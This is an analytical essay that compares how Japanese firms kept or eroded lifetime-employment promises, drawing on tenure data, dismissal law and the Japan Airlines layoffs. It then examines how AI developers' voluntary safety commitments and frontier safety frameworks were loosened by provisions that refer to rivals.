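The effect may have been small partly because firms had other ways to reduce costs. Fukuda cites research by Gregory Jackson on government survey data from 2000 to 2003, which found that firms rarely dismissed anyone and mainly cut hiring, offered early retirement and moved people to other jobs or companies. Transfers within a group became less useful after 2000, when new accounting rules made firms report results for the whole group, including the cost of surplus staff at subsidiaries.

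Firms could also expand abroad. Schoppa (2006) argues in *Race to the Bottom* that foreign production gave manufacturers the "luxury" of keeping lifetime employment for core workers at home. Measured by value added, the share of Japanese manufacturing output produced abroad rose from 3% in 1985 to 18% in 2003. Canon's head of strategic planning told Schoppa in 2002 that the company's Chinese production workers were as productive as those in identical Japanese plants, for about 5% of the wage. Many of Canon's 20,000 production workers in Japan were therefore dispensable, and the manager said the company kept them "only because Japan has a lifetime employment system". When Canon moved production overseas, it converted its Japanese factories to more advanced products instead of closing them.

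This was expensive, and Schoppa thinks the whole country suffered for it, including young people who could not find regular jobs. But this approach kept the promise to existing staff, even at a company whose planners could see that breaking it would save money.

### What the comparisons can't settle

All of these studies compare firms that have more foreign shareholders with firms that have fewer. Nobody assigned the shareholders at random, so the firms may differ in other ways. Statistical controls can adjust for measured differences, such as profits and size, but not for a new president's plans or a coming product failure. If foreign funds chose healthy companies, the studies would understate the funds' pressure for cuts, and if they chose companies about to restructure, the studies would overstate it.

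Such comparisons also miss anything that affected every firm at once. Suppose the growth of foreign ownership had convinced all Japanese managers that investors would no longer tolerate surplus staff. Firms with no foreign shareholders would then have cut as many jobs as the others, and the comparison would show no effect even though the change in ownership had caused all of the cuts. Safety in numbers makes this a real concern. If pressure from foreign owners led a few firms to cut jobs, and their example made it easier for the rest to follow, the studies would attribute only the first few firms' cuts to foreign owners.

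Fukuda's figures also cover only the parent company and leave out temporary agency workers. They would therefore show the same loss of 500 regular employees whether a parent moved them to a subsidiary or replaced them with agency workers, but only the replacement would reduce the number of people promised lifetime employment.

A better test would need a change in ownership that had nothing to do with the firms themselves. The 2001 law that forced banks to sell shares only partly meets this condition. Parliament passed it to make the banks safer, not in response to anything their clients had done, but the banks could choose which shares to sell, so whether a firm lost its bank shareholder could still depend on how well the firm was doing.

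## Has lifetime employment ended?

Employees who had already settled in at a firm were as likely to stay in the 2010s as in the 1980s, according to data on job tenure. Many commentators had concluded that lifetime employment was over after the job cuts of the 1990s, when more than half of the listed firms in Ahmadjian and Robinson's study cut their workforce sharply at least once. However, young men now take longer to settle in, and since 2022, when the tenure data end, a growing number of profitable companies have paid older staff to leave.

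### How to calculate a retention rate

The ten-year job retention rate is the estimated chance that an employee will still be at the same firm ten years later. Japan's Employment Status Survey, which runs every five years, does not follow individuals, so researchers estimate the rate by comparing the same generation in two surveys.

Suppose that in 2012, 60 of every 100 men aged 35 to 39 had been with their employer for at least five years. By 2022 these men are 45 to 49, and 48 of every 100 have been with their employer for at least 15 years. Those 48 already had at least five years' service in 2012, so they were among the original 60, and the retention rate is 80%.

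Kambayashi and Kato calculated such rates for seven overlapping decades, from 1982–1992 to 2012–2022. They focused on people aged 30 to 44 at the start of each decade, because older workers' rates also depend on the retirement age and young Japanese workers often change jobs before settling. Like earlier researchers, they calculated separate rates for core employees and for those with less than five years at the firm.

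### The people already inside

The rate for college-educated male core employees stayed near 80% in all seven decades. Men without degrees had a lower rate, but neither their rate nor the rates for women trended downward.

The later decades included Japan's two deepest recessions since 1980. Output fell nearly 6% in 2009 and more than 4% in 2020, compared with 1.3% in the worst year of the 1990s. Kambayashi (2015), in *The Unchanging Face of Japanese Employment*, observes that the financial crisis reduced output more in Japan than in the United States or the large European economies, but raised unemployment relatively little. This fits the usual Japanese practice of cutting pay and hours before cutting staff.

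The method can detect a decline. Kambayashi and Kato (2017), in *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years*, also applied it to the United States. Among American college-educated men aged 30 to 34 with at least five years at their firm, the rate fell from close to 60% in the 1980s to around 40% in the 1990s, although the American survey is much smaller and its estimates less reliable. The American rate fell during a long expansion, while the rate for the same group in Japan stayed at about 80% through a decade of stagnation.

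The rate for core Japanese employees was stable through the years around 2000, when banks sold many of their shares in companies. If losing these friendly shareholders had quickly ended the promise to existing staff, the rate for 1997–2007 should have fallen.

### The people trying to get in

Among male graduates aged 20 to 24 who had recently joined a firm, the ten-year retention rate fell from over 70% in 1982–1992 to about 30% in 2012–2022. If 80% of those who stay ten years stay for another ten, a 70% rate leaves 56% with the same employer after twenty years, and a 30% rate leaves 24%. This calculation is rough because it combines rates from different groups and periods, but it shows that the share who stay twenty years can fall by more than half while the rate for core employees stays at 80%.

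The share of female graduates of the same age who stayed with their employer fell from close to 40% in 1982–1992 to under 20% in 1997–2007. There was no comparable fall among young workers without degrees. People hired in their thirties and early forties also became less likely to stay, but this decline stopped after 1997–2007.

Most young men who move between firms later settle at one. Kambayashi and Kato also measured how many people in each generation had at least five years at their firm. The table shows the results for successive generations of college-educated men as they got older.

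| Year in which the men were 30–34 | Share with 5+ years at the firm at age 30–34 (%) | At 35–39 (%) | At 40–44 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 68 | 67 | 67 |
| 2002 | 60 | 63 | 68 |
| 2007 | 55 | 64 | 67 |
| 2012 | 56 | 62 | 65 |
| 2017 | 56 | 60 | not yet known |
| 2022 | 52 | not yet known | not yet known |

The men who were in their early thirties in 2002 or 2007 had fully caught up by their early forties, so Kambayashi and Kato call the delay temporary. That is true so far for each generation, but the delay has grown across generations. The share of men who had settled by their late thirties fell from 67% to 60% over twenty years, and it is too early to know whether the two youngest generations will catch up. Among men without degrees, the share with five years' service at age 25 to 29 fell from 52.5% in 1982 to 39.1% in 2022.

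Settling with an employer late can reduce a worker's earnings. Kambayashi compared the pay of university graduates who had joined a workplace straight from their studies and never left. At the median workplace in 2000, those in their fifties earned 2.44 times as much as those in their twenties. A man who settles at 38 misses much of that increase if his new employer also pays by length of service.

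### The case for decline

In 2013 the economists Daiji Kawaguchi and Yuko Ueno published *Declining Long-Term Employment in Japan*. As Kambayashi and Kato summarize it, part of the paper's argument concerns a second government survey, the Basic Survey of Wage Structure, which collects information from employers. Kawaguchi and Ueno suspected that employers did not randomly choose which employees to report on, and that this made long service look more common than it was.

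This criticism does not apply directly to Kambayashi and Kato's estimates, which come from a household survey, the Employment Status Survey. But several other studies that found no collapse of long-term employment used the employer survey, so the case for stability has less independent support than the number of studies suggests.

The two sides also disagree about which workers to count. When young people take longer to settle, the average time workers spend at one firm falls, even if nobody over 35 leaves. A researcher interested in the typical worker can reasonably call this a decline. A researcher asking whether firms kept their commitment to existing employees would look at the core, and find no decline by 2022. The core is more relevant to whether the promise survived, but young workers matter for how long it can last, because they will later make up the core.

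### Where the non-regular jobs came from

The growth of non-regular work mostly matched a decline in self-employment, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that firms replaced secure jobs with insecure ones. In Kambayashi's account, non-regular employees' share of the workforce grew by 12.5 percentage points from the early 1980s to the late 2000s. Over the same period, the share of self-employed people and others outside regular firms fell by 9.7 points, while regular employees' share fell by only 2.5 points.

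Non-regular workers can become a much larger share of employees while the number of regular employees barely changes. If a workforce of 100 people goes from 60 regular employees, 12 non-regular employees and 28 self-employed to 57.5, 24.5 and 18, the non-regular share of employees rises from 17% to 30%. Regular jobs did shrink noticeably in food manufacturing, communications, finance and transport, where the government had privatized or deregulated major businesses.

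These totals don't show who got the remaining regular jobs. A shopkeeper's son who takes a part-time job in a supermarket may be better off than his father, who had no paid holidays. A graduate who takes the same job because large firms have stopped hiring has lost something earlier graduates could expect. The totals also end well before 2024, when non-regular workers reached 37.3% of employees.

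Firms decide who counts as a regular employee. In earlier work, Kambayashi and Kato found that a worker's job title predicted pay, training and the risk of leaving better than contract length did. Most of the new non-regular workers had contracts with no fixed end date, but their employers did not treat them as part of the core workforce.

### Cutting staff without breaking the promise

A firm can shrink slightly without dismissals by freezing hiring for a year, and much further by hiring slowly for many years. Suppose a company has 1,000 regular employees, of whom 25 retire each year, and hires only 12 graduates a year to replace them. After ten years it has 870 employees, and the burden has fallen on the 130 young people it would have hired if it had replaced every retiree.

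Long years of cost cutting held down hiring at many Japanese companies and left them extremely short of people in their thirties and forties, according to the labor economist Yoshio Higuchi. He was speaking in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *産業雇用安定センター40周年、その先へ*, a sponsored feature about a job-placement organization. The government and business groups set up the organization in 1987, and it has arranged more than 280,000 secondments and transfers between companies. During the pandemic it found temporary placements for airline and airport staff who had no work.

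This explains how retention could stay stable while so many firms downsized. Studies of downsizing measure the size of the workforce, which falls when a firm stops hiring, but retention rates track people already employed there. It also means that pressure on a costly promise may first appear where the firm has not yet promised anything. For AI developers, that would be in new products and new kinds of risk, more than in the models their frameworks already cover.

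Protecting existing staff in this way also created an age imbalance. A company that hires few graduates for twenty years ends up with many well-paid employees in their fifties and too few people to replace them. Some companies are now trying to correct this by paying the older employees to leave.

### Early retirement at profitable companies

Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit research firm, counts the listed companies that invite staff to take early or voluntary retirement. In the first months of 2021, during the pandemic, 50 companies did so, and about 70% of them were making losses (Jiji Press, *上場企業、希望退職1万人超 大半赤字、コロナ禍の傷深く*, 2021). In 2025, 43 companies did, and about 70% of them were profitable (Jiji Press, *More Profit-Making Companies Cutting Jobs in Japan*, 2026).

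The number of people affected had also risen. *Voluntary Retirements at Japanese Listed Companies Expected to Exceed 10,000 in 2024* (2024) reports 9,219 people by mid-November that year, about three times as many as in 2023. The 2025 count had reached 11,045 by 10 November, the highest since 2021, and The Japan Times (2025) reports that profitable companies accounted for 77% of that total.

Mitsubishi Electric, for example, offered voluntary retirement in December 2025 and January 2026 to employees aged 53 or older, who made up a quarter of its workforce, and 2,378 applied. The company was expecting a record profit and said it wanted to rebalance its workforce and promote younger people. Panasonic expected about 12,000 people to leave across its group while still making a profit. In 2026, the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, known for solid results and good pay, offered voluntary retirement for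 the second year running, according to 印南's *〈再びMRに大ナタ〉第一三共が｢2年連続のリストラ｣へ* (2026).

These programs are still rare. Japan has well over 3,000 listed companies, so 43 is little more than 1% of them. The offers also come late in a career. Around 1980 the promise ended at 55, so an employee who left at 53 would have given up two years of guaranteed work. With a retirement age of 60 or 65, the same employee gives up seven or twelve. The longer promise visibly raised retention rates for people in their early fifties over the four decades to 2022, most strongly among those with at least five years' service.

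Investors may be part of the reason for the new programs. The Japan Times mentions that activist shareholders and the Tokyo Stock Exchange have demanded better returns, which has led companies to cut costs. Koji Hayashi of the Japan Research Institute instead emphasizes fast technological change and competition from foreign companies that cut jobs more readily. Neither explanation is based on comparing the companies that made these offers with similar ones that did not. An aging workforce would also give managers a reason to make such offers, whoever owned the shares.

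### Applying the three tests

Companies have become more open about wanting long-serving employees to leave. In 1993 Pioneer threatened to dismiss 35 managers, then backed down. In 2026 Mitsubishi Electric's president, Kei Uruma, publicly defended a program that offered employees money to leave, which 2,378 people had joined in a year of record profit. He said the company needed staff who could expand its digital services. The comparison is imperfect because Mitsubishi Electric did not threaten dismissal. Companies still avoid saying that they will dismiss regular employees, but they are less willing to say that everyone should stay until retirement. Hayashi thinks their belief in long-term employment is changing, partly because more of them now base pay on the job instead of on seniority.

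**Practice.** Firms largely kept the promise to core employees until 2022, but an important doubt remains because the retention rate does not distinguish people who resign from people who lose their jobs. If 20 of every 100 employees left in each of two decades, the rate would be 80% in both, even if 5 were dismissed in the first decade and 15 in the second. Kambayashi reports a separate check on the risk of losing a job. In 1997, this risk was 5 percentage points lower for Japanese employees with at least 15 years' service than for recent hires, compared with a difference of 3.5 points in the United States. The Japanese pattern was essentially the same in 2007, while the American risk had risen at every length of service. So dismissals had not replaced resignations by then, but this check does not cover the next 15 years and cannot identify people who resigned under pressure.

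The data on retention also end before most of the recent early-retirement programs. If the survey keeps to its five-year schedule, the next one will be in 2027. Researchers will need to look at workers in their fifties, because the main estimates start with people aged 30 to 44 and could miss many workers who accept an offer at 53 or later.

Kambayashi and Kato find no fall in the overall share of people with five years' service, although young men's share fell and women's rose at almost every age. For women aged 30 to 34, the share rose from 26% in 1982 to 45% in 2022 among those with college degrees, and from 15% to 37% among those without. Many more Japanese women now stay in paid work through their early thirties, which would raise these figures even if firms had not promised them long-term employment.

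Employees with five years' service may also never have been promised a job until retirement. A part-time shop assistant who has worked at the same supermarket for six years, for example, counts as a core employee in the tenure data. Kambayashi and Kato's 2017 study included non-regular workers, so long-serving part-timers could keep the core's share stable while fewer people held the kind of job that large firms promised in 1980. The small decline in regular employment up to the late 2000s suggests this had not happened on a large scale by then. For the years since, a better test would count only regular employees and follow them from their first job.

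## What did the law contribute?

Japanese law made it harder to dismiss regular employees, but it probably did not create the practice of keeping them. Judges appear to have turned the methods large firms already used to avoid dismissals into a legal test. Researchers disagree about how much that test protected jobs.

### From free dismissal to Article 16

The Civil Code of 1896 let either side end an open-ended employment contract with two weeks' notice. The Labor Standards Act of 1947 lengthened the employer's notice to thirty days but still required no reason. According to Sugeno and Yamakoshi's *Dismissals in Japan* (2014), lower courts began to void dismissals in the 1950s under a general principle against the abuse of rights. In theory the worker had to prove the abuse, but in practice judges soon made employers justify the dismissal.

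The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in cases from 1975 and 1977. The second involved a radio announcer who overslept his 6 a.m. news bulletin twice in two weeks. The station had to cancel the first bulletin and start the second five minutes late. According to The Japan Times' *Oversleeping radio anchor set tough precedent for firing staff* (2012), he did not report the second incident, then lied about it when his superiors made him write a report. The court still ruled the dismissal invalid, holding that an employer with real grounds for dismissal could still be abusing its rights if dismissal was too harsh in the circumstances.

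A dismissal in Japan is void unless the employer has sound, objective reasons for it and society would consider it appropriate. Parliament added this rule to the Labor Standards Act in 2003, and it became Article 16 of the Labor Contracts Act in 2007. If a dismissal is void, the employee legally still has the job, and the employer owes the wages missed since the dismissal. But the employee has no right to return to work, so the employer can keep paying them to stay away.

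### The four criteria

After the oil crisis of 1973, lower courts heard many cases about workers who had done nothing wrong but whose employers wanted fewer staff. Judges came to examine four things:

- **Necessity:** whether the firm had a business need to reduce its workforce.
- **Efforts to avoid dismissal:** whether it had first tried measures such as cutting overtime, freezing hiring, transferring staff, inviting voluntary retirement or letting non-regular workers go.
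- **Selection:** whether it chose people by objective and reasonable standards.
- **Consultation:** whether it explained its plans to the union or employees and negotiated in good faith.

Large firms had been using most of these avoidance measures for years. In 1979 the Tokyo High Court justified the criteria by pointing to lifetime employment. It reasoned that workers planned their lives around a permanent job, so employers should not be free to end it whenever business required. A 1967 ruling had applied the same link literally. It upheld the dismissal of an American at the Japanese branch of the Singer sewing machine company because the court thought protection based on a Japanese custom did not cover Americans.

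The four criteria do not appear in the statute, and as of 2018 the Supreme Court had not formally adopted them. It is also unsettled how strictly they apply. JILPT, a Japanese labor research institute, describes them as requirements that an employer must meet in full, while Sugeno and Yamakoshi call them factors that courts consider. In 2023 a court took the looser view. Monolith Law Office reports that Carnival Japan, which could no longer run cruises because of the pandemic, dismissed staff without first inviting voluntary retirement. The court accepted this because such an offer might have driven away specialists the company needed to restart.

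### Japan Airlines through the four criteria

Japan Airlines (JAL) filed for bankruptcy in January 2010. A state-backed fund agreed to invest ¥350 billion, creditors gave up about ¥500 billion and shareholders lost their entire investment. The rescue plan called for cutting the group's workforce from 48,714 to about 32,600 by March 2011. On the last day of 2010 the airline dismissed 81 pilots and 84 cabin attendants. Seventy-one of the attendants took their case to the Tokyo High Court, which ruled against them in June 2014.

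The attendants argued that JAL no longer needed to cut anyone. The plan called for the equivalent of 4,120 working attendants, and in September the airline had expected to have 606 too many. By the attendants' count, departures had left only 4,042 by the end of December. They also argued that JAL was beating its profit targets and that dismissing all 165 people saved only about ¥2 billion a year. ALPA Japan (2014), a pilots' union newsletter, quotes the airline's chairman as saying soon afterwards that keeping the 165 would not have been impossible. But the court found the attendants' count unreliable, partly because it left out about 130 attendants in management posts. The court also held that a bankrupt company could establish that cuts were necessary by showing that they were a reasonable part of its rescue plan.

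Pressure from JAL's banks helped make its dismissals lawful. The banks had made progress on job cuts a condition for discussing new loans, and asked about it at monthly meetings. On 15 November the bankruptcy trustee announced that JAL would dismiss people if too few volunteered to leave. Three days later, the day before the deadline, the plan finally had enough creditor votes. The court thought the need to satisfy the lenders justified both the dismissals and their timing.

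JAL had also tried to avoid dismissals. It had cut pay, and 1,367 attendants had left under an early-retirement offer that spring. Another 763 accepted voluntary retirement in the autumn. The union proposed unpaid leave, half-time work and opening the retirement offer to younger staff. JAL refused the first two because they would not remove the surplus permanently, and it lowered the minimum age for the offer only from 45 to 42. The court considered JAL's efforts sufficient.

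JAL selected people first by their record of sick leave and other long absences, then by performance reviews and finally by age, starting with the oldest. The age rule meant that people who had kept their side of the employment bargain longest were among the first to be dismissed. The attendants objected that older people would struggle to find work, and that French and German rules treat age and long service as reasons for protection. The court replied that the criteria left managers no room to single out individuals. It also noted that older attendants cost more, had fewer years left to work and received larger retirement payments. The attendants who sued were entitled to an average of about ¥29.5 million each.

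On consultation, JAL said it had met the attendants' union 17 times in three months. The court accepted that the airline had held many talks with its unions, and noted that it had softened the sick-leave rule after another union objected. But during a strike vote, officials had told the attendants' union that the state-backed fund would not invest if the vote succeeded. The court held that this statement would not invalidate the dismissals even if it was unlawful. Judges in a separate case found it was unlawful interference, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand, according to *Supreme Court recognizes JAL's unfair labor practices over mass dismissal* (2016) in Japan Press Weekly, a left-wing publication.

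JAL returned to the stock exchange in September 2012. By the attendants' count, it hired 1,580 new cabin attendants from April of that year. The law did not oblige it to offer those jobs to the people it had dismissed. In January 2015, a court ruled in favor of an employee dismissed in the same reorganization. The Osaka High Court reversed that decision in 2016, and the Supreme Court ended the case a year later, according to a summary by Hiroshima Prefecture.

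A company in better financial health might well have lost. Employment Law Worldview's *The Japanese Layoff That Didn't Fly*, a law firm's blog post, describes a foreign airline whose layoffs failed in court because it had no economic need to restructure. A Japanese case note on a ruling from 2000 counts more than 100 lawsuits over economic dismissals since 1990 and finds that judges voided about 70% of the dismissals. Most dismissals never reach a judgment, so that share is weak evidence about a typical dismissal. The lawsuits were also few compared with the hundreds of listed firms that cut staff in the same decade, mostly without dismissals.

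### Paying firms to keep idle staff

The government has also made the promise cheaper to keep. Since 1975 it has reimbursed firms for part of the pay of workers they keep on the payroll when there is no work. The program is now called the Employment Adjustment Subsidy, and employers fund it through their employment insurance premiums. A firm that sends workers home for lack of work must normally pay them at least 60% of their average wage. In ordinary times the subsidy covers half of that allowance for large firms and two thirds for small ones, up to a daily limit. It can also help pay for training and temporary transfers to other companies.

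Suppose a large firm has 100 idle workers who normally earn ¥12,000 a day. It must pay each of them at least ¥7,200 a day, which comes to ¥43.2 million over 60 working days. The subsidy reduces its cost to ¥21.6 million. During the pandemic the government raised the daily limit on the subsidy to ¥15,000 per worker and reimbursed some firms in full, so those firms could keep idle staff at almost no wage cost.

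Penalties and subsidies can have the same effect on a firm's choice. In the earlier two-firm example, a manager with a 20% yearly risk of removal gains 28 from breaking the promise and about 21.4 from keeping it. Either a one-time legal penalty of 6.6 or a subsidy of about 1.8 for each year the manager keeps the promise would close the gap. The subsidy spreads the cost of the promise across all employers, including those that never made one.

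Such payments suit a temporary slump better than a permanent loss of business. Much of the money may also go to firms that would have kept their workers anyway, and some may keep people in jobs that will never recover.

### Law or custom?

Foreign observers have often described dismissal in Japan as almost impossible. In 2004 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ranked Japan's protection of permanent workers against individual dismissal among the strictest. By 2013 it had reassessed the rules and placed Japan in the least strict third of its members. Most disputes also end cheaply for employers. Sugeno and Yamakoshi cite a survey of labor tribunals, a quick procedure before a judge and two experts, in which the average payment was about ¥1 million, or three to four months' salary. In government conciliation, about two thirds of successful cases ended with payments of between ¥50,000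 and ¥400,000. But an employer that fights to a judgment and loses may owe a year or more of back pay and have to keep paying the salary.

Kambayashi and Kato summarize the dispute over whether these rules explain long tenure. Chuma (1998) and Ono and Rebick (2003) argue that legal changes after the first oil crisis made dismissal increasingly difficult. On their account, the law made the labor market more rigid and held back the growth of a market for experienced workers. Kambayashi and Kawaguchi (2008) reply that the legal framework was fairly stable until at least 1997.

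The two claims disagree more about what happened to the law than about what effect it had. A rule that never changed can still hold a practice in place. The retention data can't show how much the law contributed, because the earliest Japanese estimates start in 1977, after the Supreme Court had ruled. Comparisons with the United States don't help much either, because American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so the two countries differ in law as well as custom. Most other Western countries, like Japan, require a good reason for dismissal, and the gap in tenure between Japan and Western Europe is smaller than the gap between Japan and the United States.

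Other researchers think the practice could sustain itself. Aoki (2000) and Moriguchi and Ono (2006) expect it to last because job security encourages training and other institutions depend on it. An earlier paper by Moriguchi and Ono, as summarized by Blomström and La Croix, lists court rulings as one of several supports, along with company unions, stable shareholders, welfare policy and the stigma attached to changing employers. Blomström and La Croix predicted in 2005 that the old norms would eventually "make a fast exit" once laid-off employees in their forties and fifties could find new jobs more easily. That had not happened by 2022.

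Kambayashi offers a more direct test. Japanese textbooks and court rulings on dismissal distinguish workers by whether their contract has an end date, not by their job title. If the law were the main source of job security, a part-timer with an open-ended contract should be about as secure as a regular employee. But he and Kato found that job title mattered more than contract type for a worker's risk of leaving. He concludes that customs agreed between managers and workers, which he calls "living law", shape the labor market more than statutes do.

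Part of the gap that Kambayashi attributes to custom may come from the courts, which treat cutting non-regular workers as a way to avoid dismissing regular ones. The legal criteria therefore favor letting non-regular workers go first. Judges also tend to be more lenient when a firm dismisses a well-paid specialist hired in mid-career.

The case note from around 2000 describes some judges starting to relax the four criteria. If strict rulings had been the main reason core employees kept their jobs, their retention should have dropped in the following decade, and it did not. This is only weak evidence, because the relaxation was partial and parliament wrote the general rule into law soon afterwards. Custom seems to explain more of core employees' long tenure than the law does, though the law made open dismissal slow and uncertain enough that firms preferred other methods.

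### What the law left open

The law restricts dismissal much more tightly than other ways of shrinking a workforce. Guidelines from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare start their account of the employment contract with "Freedom of hiring". Firms can legally stop recruiting for years, and this put much of the burden of shrinking workforces on young people.

Firms may also ask employees to resign as long as they do not coerce them, but the line between asking and coercing is hard to enforce. The JAL attendants said that managers had taken people who met the selection criteria off flights, told them to wait at home from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., and called them to interviews about leaving. An employee who accepts a package and resigns is not contesting a dismissal, so the employer never has to show a court that it needed the cuts.

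The law has extended job security for older workers, but in a weaker form. Since 2013 employers have had to offer work up to the age at which the public pension starts, which is rising to 65. They may still end regular employment at 60 and rehire people on fixed-term contracts, usually on different terms.

Fixed-term workers also have some protection. Since the 1970s, courts have blocked employers from refusing to renew a contract when repeated renewals have made it resemble a permanent job. Under a 2012 law, a worker whose contracts with one employer total more than five years can also demand an open-ended contract, though not the pay or status of a regular employee. The count started in April 2013, so the first workers qualified in April 2018. A gap of six months between contracts normally resets the count.

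Many employers responded to the rule, which was meant to make these jobs more secure, by making sure that nobody reached five years. *The deepening divide In Japanese employment* (2022) describes an education company in Tokyo with about 40 employees, whose contract staff had been able to stay for 10 to 20 years. After the change, the company limited their contracts to five years in total and required a break of six months, later a year, before rehiring anyone. Few people could afford that. Of the 21 staff working there in July 2018, two remained three years later, and nearly all the others had left because their contracts had run out.

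According to the article, employers across Japan now replace nearly all contract workers every three to five years. Its evidence from one small company can't support such a broad claim, and it doesn't show how many workers gained open-ended contracts elsewhere. But employers in general had an incentive to replace workers, because they knew about the threshold in advance and replacing a worker before it was cheaper than making a permanent commitment.

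### The order of events

The promise of lifetime employment came before most of the law that protects it. Companies and unions worked out the bargain in the 1950s, and judges based the four criteria on it in the 1970s. The general rule against abusive dismissal is a partial exception, because lower courts were developing it while the bargain was still taking shape. Those courts did not openly rely on Japanese employment customs until the 1960s. Parliament acted last, in 2003, after banks had sold many of the shares that once protected managers.

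Because the practice came before the law, the law was easier to apply. Judges deciding whether a firm had done enough to avoid dismissals could compare it with what respectable employers normally did. This order also limited the law's reach. The courts made it harder for firms to abandon a promise they had already made, but gave other firms little reason to make one. The conversion rule of 2012 tried to extend security to workers whose employers had never promised it, and some of those employers avoided the duty by ending the workers' employment sooner. Some lawmakers now regulate AI safety promises, and they have much less settled practice to draw on.

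## What have AI developers promised, and what happened when rivals pressed ahead?

Most leading AI developers still publish a safety framework, but since 2024 several have weakened their most costly commitment, to hold back a dangerous model. Newer versions let a company relax its safeguards or skip a pause when rivals are less careful or close behind. Companies have still held back some models, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed a training run without waiting for other developers to do the same.

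### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share what they learned about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, make AI-generated images and audio identifiable, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

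*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments down into 30 specific promises, none of which is to delay or withhold a model. The original text applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company that trailed the leaders could have released new models that the text didn't cover. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

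AI developers made their promises to hold back in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made "if-then" commitments to add a certain safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain such frameworks and set risk thresholds that trigger specific safeguards, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published such a framework. A company can usually report on its models without losing many sales, but a pause could cost it months of revenue.

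### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies yes or no on each of the 30 promises. A company earned a yes if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept the promise. Press reports and leaks did not count. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

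The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment has three parts: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Together, the 16 companies earned about 8 of 48 possible points, and 11 of them earned none.

A company could score low and still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may keep quiet about its security so as not to help thieves. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own. Companies that scored high might have done the same things without making a promise. The study by Wang and colleagues is a much weaker test of practice than the Japanese tenure data, because it measures how much of the promised conduct an outsider could confirm at the end of 2024, which was about half. They suggest that companies report,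 six months after making a commitment, what they did to fulfill it.

### How rivals entered the frameworks

The early frameworks contained almost nothing about competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the research organization GovAI, traces how that changed. The table adds Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which came after the brief.

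| Developer | First version | Later provisions about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | October 2024: might lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. February 2026: will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | 2023: none | April 2025: may adjust safeguards if another developer has a high-risk model without comparable ones |
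| Google DeepMind | 2024: none | February 2025: may adopt its measures depending on whether others adopt similar ones. September 2025: dropped that line, but may lower security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |

Under its provision, OpenAI must first find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards in this way, it would also press for US regulation to reduce the overall risk.

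Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further. Apart from exceptions for reckless rivals, the old policy required a pause if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, regardless of who was ahead. In the new text, as Axios quotes it, Anthropic promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic itself decides whether it has one.

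This wording puts the duty to stop on the company that can stop with the least harm to its position. But if every developer adopted it, only the leader would ever have to stop, and nobody would have to in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

### Marginal risk and slow accumulation

The 2024 and 2025 provisions rest on marginal risk. If a dangerous capability is already on sale elsewhere, the argument goes, strict safeguards on one more model make the world little safer and heavily burden its developer. Williams and colleagues think measuring added risk is generally sensible, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

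To use a provision like OpenAI's, a company must establish that a rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk. Each of these is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter safeguards. A company will know even less about a competitor's model, and it may not be able to see some of the competitor's safeguards.

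Total risk can also rise when a second company relaxes its safeguards. Some harms grow with the number of users, so two companies offering chatbots that give dangerous mental health advice do more damage than one. An attacker may also be able to do more with two models that have different abilities than with either alone.

Even an accurate comparison with rivals' models can allow risk to build up, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" effect. Suppose that the most dangerous model on the market has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, and that every developer considers an increase of up to a tenth over its rival's risk too small to matter. If the companies take turns releasing models at that limit, the chance is 1.1% after the first release, 2.6% after ten and nearly 10% after 24. No release breaks the rule, because each company compares its model only with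 the last one. A company that had promised never to exceed 2% would not have made the eighth release. Nor would one that measured added risk against a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, and allowed no more than a doubling.

Meta's framework classifies a model as critical only if a threat could not happen without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies would both fall below the threshold, because an attacker could use either one.

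Safeguards can also fall suddenly. In Granovetter's terms, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to rivals gives it a low threshold for doing so, since one careless competitor may be enough. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer prevents a complete collapse, but its minimum level of protection then depends on the least careful company. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

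A promise that depends on what rivals do can still be strong. In the repeated game between two firms, fear of losing the other's cooperation stops each from cheating. A provision like OpenAI's could deter a rival in the same way, because a careless developer would lose its head start once others relaxed their safeguards too. But the penalty would come only after the dangerous model was in use, and the public would bear the extra risk.

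### Following the text

A company can also leave the wording of its framework unchanged but interpret it loosely. Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to these policies, describes three cases.

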